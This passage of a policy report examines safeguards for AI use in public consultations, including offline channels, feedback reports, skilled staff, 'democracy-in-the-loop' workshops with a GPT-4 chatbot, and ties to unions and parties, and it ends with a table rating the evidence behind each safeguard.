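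Advisory councils can bring in such objections, but like Amsterdam's Participation Council, they often lack the power to act on them. Green proposes involving the public earlier, before a government adopts an algorithm. The agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this explanation.

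This is Green's proposal, though it resembles the rules in American cities where elected councils must approve police surveillance technology. It would suit a tool like Consult, which many departments could use for years, but would be excessive for a village that wants help sorting 90 comments about a bench. Another weakness is that the public would vote before knowing the results. In Boston, parents supported the aims of a new school timetable, then objected when they saw their own school's hours.

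### Offline channels

A process that runs entirely online shuts out people with poor connections, old phones or little confidence using the internet. São Paulo's website does not offer translation into other languages or adaptations for people with impaired vision. Most of the proposals in 2025 came from public hearings, which is good evidence that an offline route brings in ideas a website would miss, but residents still had to vote online.

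The OECD suggests that governments spend the money AI saves on in-person and low-tech formats. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the German partner foundation's short version of the OECD report, repeats this advice and describes a digital compromise in Bogotá, where residents can use a chatbot through WhatsApp, which they may already have. São Paulo would probably gain from something similar, since few people visit its website by phone.

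Offline channels offer weaker protection against AI itself. Officials may type up the notes from a hearing and give them to the same software that processes the online responses, so the comments of someone who came to the hearing to avoid AI would still end up in its summary. To keep people who distrust AI involved, a city would have to promise that a person will read what they say. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey in Germany suggests that such a promise would attract some of them, but nobody has tested it in a real consultation.

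### A report on what happened to each contribution

Dean points out that people who answer consultations rarely learn what difference they made. If they hear nothing, they cannot tell whether officials rejected their argument or never saw it, and they have no basis for an objection. De Liddo and colleagues held five workshops with 35 people from charities, advocacy groups and other civic organisations. One of the four main difficulties that emerged was a lack of clarity about how contributions lead to results and affect policy.

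A report to each respondent could list the themes the software assigned to their response, which would let them spot a misreading. A useful report would also state whether a person read the response, what the council decided on each point and why. Software makes such reports affordable. Dean imagines a system that goes further by automatically notifying people when their views appear in a policy or a law. He worries that if such a system also collected the views automatically, for example from social media, taking part would become passive and might no longer count as participation.

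There is little evidence that reporting back changes decisions. In an OECD survey cited by Bertelsmann Stiftung, 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions had high trust in their government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. This fits the idea that visible influence builds trust, but people who trust their government may also be more likely to believe they have influence. São Paulo gives some reason for doubt, because the city already held hearings to explain its decisions and hardly anyone came.

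The main risk is that an LLM can write 2,000 polite letters saying the council considered every comment carefully, whether or not anybody did. The people who made the decision therefore have to give the reasons for it themselves. If forty people raised the same objection, one honest paragraph from the responsible official would be better than forty personalised letters.

### Staff who can question the tool

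Officials who don't understand a tool are more likely to trust it when they shouldn't, and to depend on the company that sold it. Sousa and colleagues recommend permanent teams that combine data science, political science, law, ethics and communication, with continuous training. The OECD finds that skills gaps are especially large in local governments, which ran most of the AI participation projects it studied. A city without skilled staff may buy a complete service and be unable to leave without losing its data. The OECD advises cities to insist on owning their data, being able to leave the contract and having tools that work with other suppliers' systems.

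The European Union has a framework of the skills officials need in technology, management, and policy, law and ethics. The framework seems sensible, but the case for training rests mostly on expert judgement. The OECD classed 32 of its 50 cases as pilots or one-off projects, so there has been little chance to compare well-staffed cities with others over several years. The West Point study suggests that training may have uneven effects. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did but rejected correct advice just as often, though they also differ from the public in ways besides training.

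Small cities could share specialists, and an official can now ask an AI model to explain what a piece of software does. But a junior official who knows that a summary is unreliable can do little about it without the authority to delay the report.

### Democracy in the loop

All these measures leave officials in charge of the tool while citizens take part. In response to two existing models, Ohren and colleagues propose "democracy-in-the-loop", in which participants examine and adjust the AI system as they use it.

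Human-in-the-loop design comes from the supervision of automatic machinery, where an operator watches a process and steps in when something goes wrong. Ohren and colleagues object that one person then stands in for everybody, usually with the job of keeping the system efficient and preventing disasters. Society-in-the-loop, which Iyad Rahwan proposed in 2018, adds the values of the wider public. People with conflicting interests give their views on the trade-offs, and a human controller runs the system accordingly. Ohren and colleagues think this approach too often assumes shared values and collects opinions without letting people keep arguing about them. In democracy-in-the-loop, a minipublic replaces the controller, and its members can keep disputing and changing the system's settings.

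If the council that wants to close a road had a human in the loop, an official would check the software's themes. With society in the loop, the council might first survey residents on how to weigh noise against trade, and the official would apply their answer. With democracy in the loop, a panel of residents would review the themes while responses were still coming in. They could split the "noise" theme in two, ask why no theme mentioned emergency vehicles, and change the list again a week later.

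Ohren and colleagues' main method is what they call "meaningful frictions". These are points where the design deliberately slows people down, so that they notice a choice the system would otherwise make for them. The idea is close to Morozov's point that inefficiency can be a virtue in disguise. They built several frictions into a chatbot that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and searched a fixed set of documents before answering:

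- **One prompt for the whole group.** Participants had to agree on a single question, which a facilitator typed in. The answer appeared on a shared screen for the group to discuss.
- **Visible profiling.** Each participant took a quiz of 30 questions that assigned them one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate". The labels influenced how the chatbot framed its answers, and participants could see and debate them.
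- **Selectable sources.** The chatbot drew on ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten press articles. Participants could see the list and choose which to use.

The chatbot gave its answers as one-page policy briefs in a flat, official tone. The designers hoped this would provoke criticism, because other research in the same project had found that people trust AI too readily when it sounds like an expert.

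### What happened in the four workshops

Ohren and colleagues tried the chatbot in four cities in autumn 2024. Every group discussed how the EU could support a fair labour market transition as AI spreads.

| City | Participants | Who they were | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | About 30 | Half from policymaking bodies, most of the rest from civil society | 2.5 hours |
| Kraków | 16 | Economics students | 5 hours |
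| Madrid | 12 | Adults aged 18 to 70, recruited through a partner organisation | 5 hours |
| Dublin | 12 | People from technology and design, at an innovation festival | 2.5 hours |

In several sessions, having to agree on one prompt led people to discuss what they wanted to know before they discussed solutions. They argued about wording and the assumptions behind it. Many found the eight labels crude and polarising, and some feared that the labels would create echo chambers. When choosing sources, participants in Kraków rejected documents from government agencies, while those in Madrid were wary of the news media.

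Participants also criticised the policy briefs for omissions and oversimplification, as the designers had hoped. In Kraków and Madrid they asked the chatbot about problems in their own cities, but it could not answer. Some software faults only frustrated participants. The discussions depended heavily on facilitators who could explain the technology and keep the debate productive, and Ohren and colleagues conclude that AI cannot yet replace these facilitators. The method would therefore not make citizens' assemblies cheaper, although saving money is one of the main reasons governments are interested in AI.

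The evidence that the frictions worked is weak. About 70 people took part, and they came through invitations, a university, a partner organisation and a festival, so many were probably more interested in technology or politics than most people. There was no control group using an ordinary chatbot. Facilitated groups often discuss what they really want to know, and these might have done so without AI. The data consisted of field notes and hour-long conversations with the facilitators afterwards, and the article reports no measurements of what participants learned or how their views changed. Two of the four authors work for the organisation that helped to design the workshops.

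The workshops also gave participants less control than the theory promises. They could choose the sources and the wording of the prompt, but the organisers had set the topic, the quiz and the labels. Participants who objected to the labels suggested improvements for future tools, but the article does not report that any group removed the labels. Ohren and colleagues accept that participants cannot redesign everything, and that whoever designs the frictions has power over the process. No decision depended on the outcome either, and people who find it interesting to argue over one prompt for half an hour in a workshop may resent doing so when their street is about to close.

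There is better evidence for a simpler friction, which is to make people reach their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this step reduced over-reliance, but participants liked and trusted the designs more without it. A city that chose its tools by user satisfaction would probably drop the step. The officials who checked Consult's themes could adopt it straight away by writing down their own themes for a sample of responses before looking at the software's.

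Friction can also shut people out. In São Paulo, the appeal form shuts out less organised councils. A parent with an hour free between shifts may prefer a chatbot that answers immediately to a deliberately slow workshop.

### Parties, unions and movements

Critics of deliberative technosolutionism would not be satisfied even if every safeguard worked, because they argue that better tools do not change who holds power. A government can still ignore the recommendations of a panel that has an open-source chatbot, selectable sources and an independent auditor. The critics would connect participation to bodies that can keep up the pressure, such as political parties, trade unions, civil society groups and social movements. They also want public debate to bring out conflicts of interest, whereas organisers of minipublics tend to look for consensus.

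Participatory budgeting gives them some support. Sousa and colleagues report that people in São Paulo mostly take part as individuals, with little involvement from organised groups, although the city has a long tradition of social mobilisation. Dean describes a similar change as budgeting moved online. The original process in Porto Alegre, Brazil, brought neighbours together to organise and argue, while many online versions feel like "civic online shopping", in which each person picks projects and leaves. Organisation also helps people use safeguards, as São Paulo's appeals showed.

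The British dispute over disability benefits supports the same conclusion, since a rebellion by MPs achieved what a list of themes from the consultation could not. But this is one case, and the MPs may have been responding partly to the public anger that the consultation recorded.

Organisations speak for their members, and some interests organise more easily than others. In a dispute over a road, shopkeepers may have a trade association and drivers a national lobby, while people who walk to the clinic have neither. Choosing participants by lot is partly a response to this problem. Party and union membership has also shrunk in many democracies, so a city that consulted only organisations might hear from fewer kinds of people than it would through an online form. The critics would reply that this is a reason to help unrepresented groups organise. They may be right, but organising takes years.

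The two approaches are more compatible than the critics suggest. Dean compares several ways of taking part in government and finds that digital technology helps most clearly with judging and monitoring what governments do. He mentions Promise Tracker, which students and parents in Brazil have used to check whether the government was keeping its promises about school meals. If a council published its consultation responses, a tenants' union could use an LLM to find what the council's summary had left out, and then campaign about it. The responses might go unread without the union, which would have to trust the summary if they weren't published.

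### A consultation that opens next month

Suppose the council with the road closure has heard the critics' case and has to open its consultation next month. It cannot create a labour movement in that time, but it could start by asking whether it needs AI at all. People Powered's *AI for Digital Democracy*, a summary of advice from practitioners, tells cities to begin with the problem they want to solve and only then consider a tool. If the council expects 200 responses, two officials can read them all in a few days.

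If it expects 2,000, it could send the draft questions now to the trade association, the disability groups, the tenants' union, the local parties, the fire service and the bus and ambulance drivers' unions, and ask what is missing. The ambulance drivers would probably mention the low bridge before the consultation opened. It could also ask these groups to hold their own meetings, offer them rooms and interpreters, and accept joint responses alongside individual ones.

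After responses arrive, representatives of several of the groups, including at least one that opposes the closure, could check the list of themes before the software applies it. The council could publish the responses without personal details, have an independent person read a random sample, and name the official accountable for the report. These steps would take some staff time but need no new law or technology.

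These safeguards would still leave the decision with the council. To shift a little power, it could promise in advance that if any organisation with, say, 100 local members formally objects, councillors will debate the objection in public and record how each voted. This would favour people who already belong to an organisation, so the council could let a petition with 100 signatures trigger the same debate and recorded vote. The critics might still say that a month is too short, since a union branch may meet only once in that time. In that case, the most useful thing the council could do is delay the closing date.

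The ratings below concern evidence that each safeguard works in public participation, or in something close to it.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named manager responsible for the outcome | Officials and suppliers blame each other or the software | Weak: sensible and cheap, but hardly tested |
| One human overseer | The software makes a mistake in a particular case | Mostly unfavourable: people accept wrong advice, reject correct advice and miss omissions |
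| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Officials rely too much on the software | Moderate: an experiment found less over-reliance, though not in a consultation |
| Open code and published data | Outsiders cannot check the system | Moderate for allowing checks, weak for changing decisions |
| Right of appeal | A wrong decision stands | Weak to moderate: 18% of São Paulo's appeals succeeded, but none concerned AI |
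| Independent audit | Repeated errors go unnoticed | Moderate for finding errors, weak for challenging the goal |
| Advisory council, or public approval before adoption | Officials alone decide whether to use a system | Weak: Amsterdam went ahead despite its council's objection, and Green's stronger version is largely untried |
| Offline channels | People without good internet access are left out | Moderate for bringing in ideas, untested for keeping people who distrust AI |
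| Report on each contribution | People cannot tell whether anyone considered their argument | Weak: people ask for it, but its effect on decisions is unknown |
| Skilled public staff | Officials cannot question the tool or leave the supplier | Weak: mostly expert judgement |
| Democracy-in-the-loop | Participants accept the tool's framing without noticing it | Weak: four small workshops without a control group |
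| Links to parties, unions and movements | Governments can ignore isolated individuals | Weak to moderate: several suggestive cases, but no controlled comparison |
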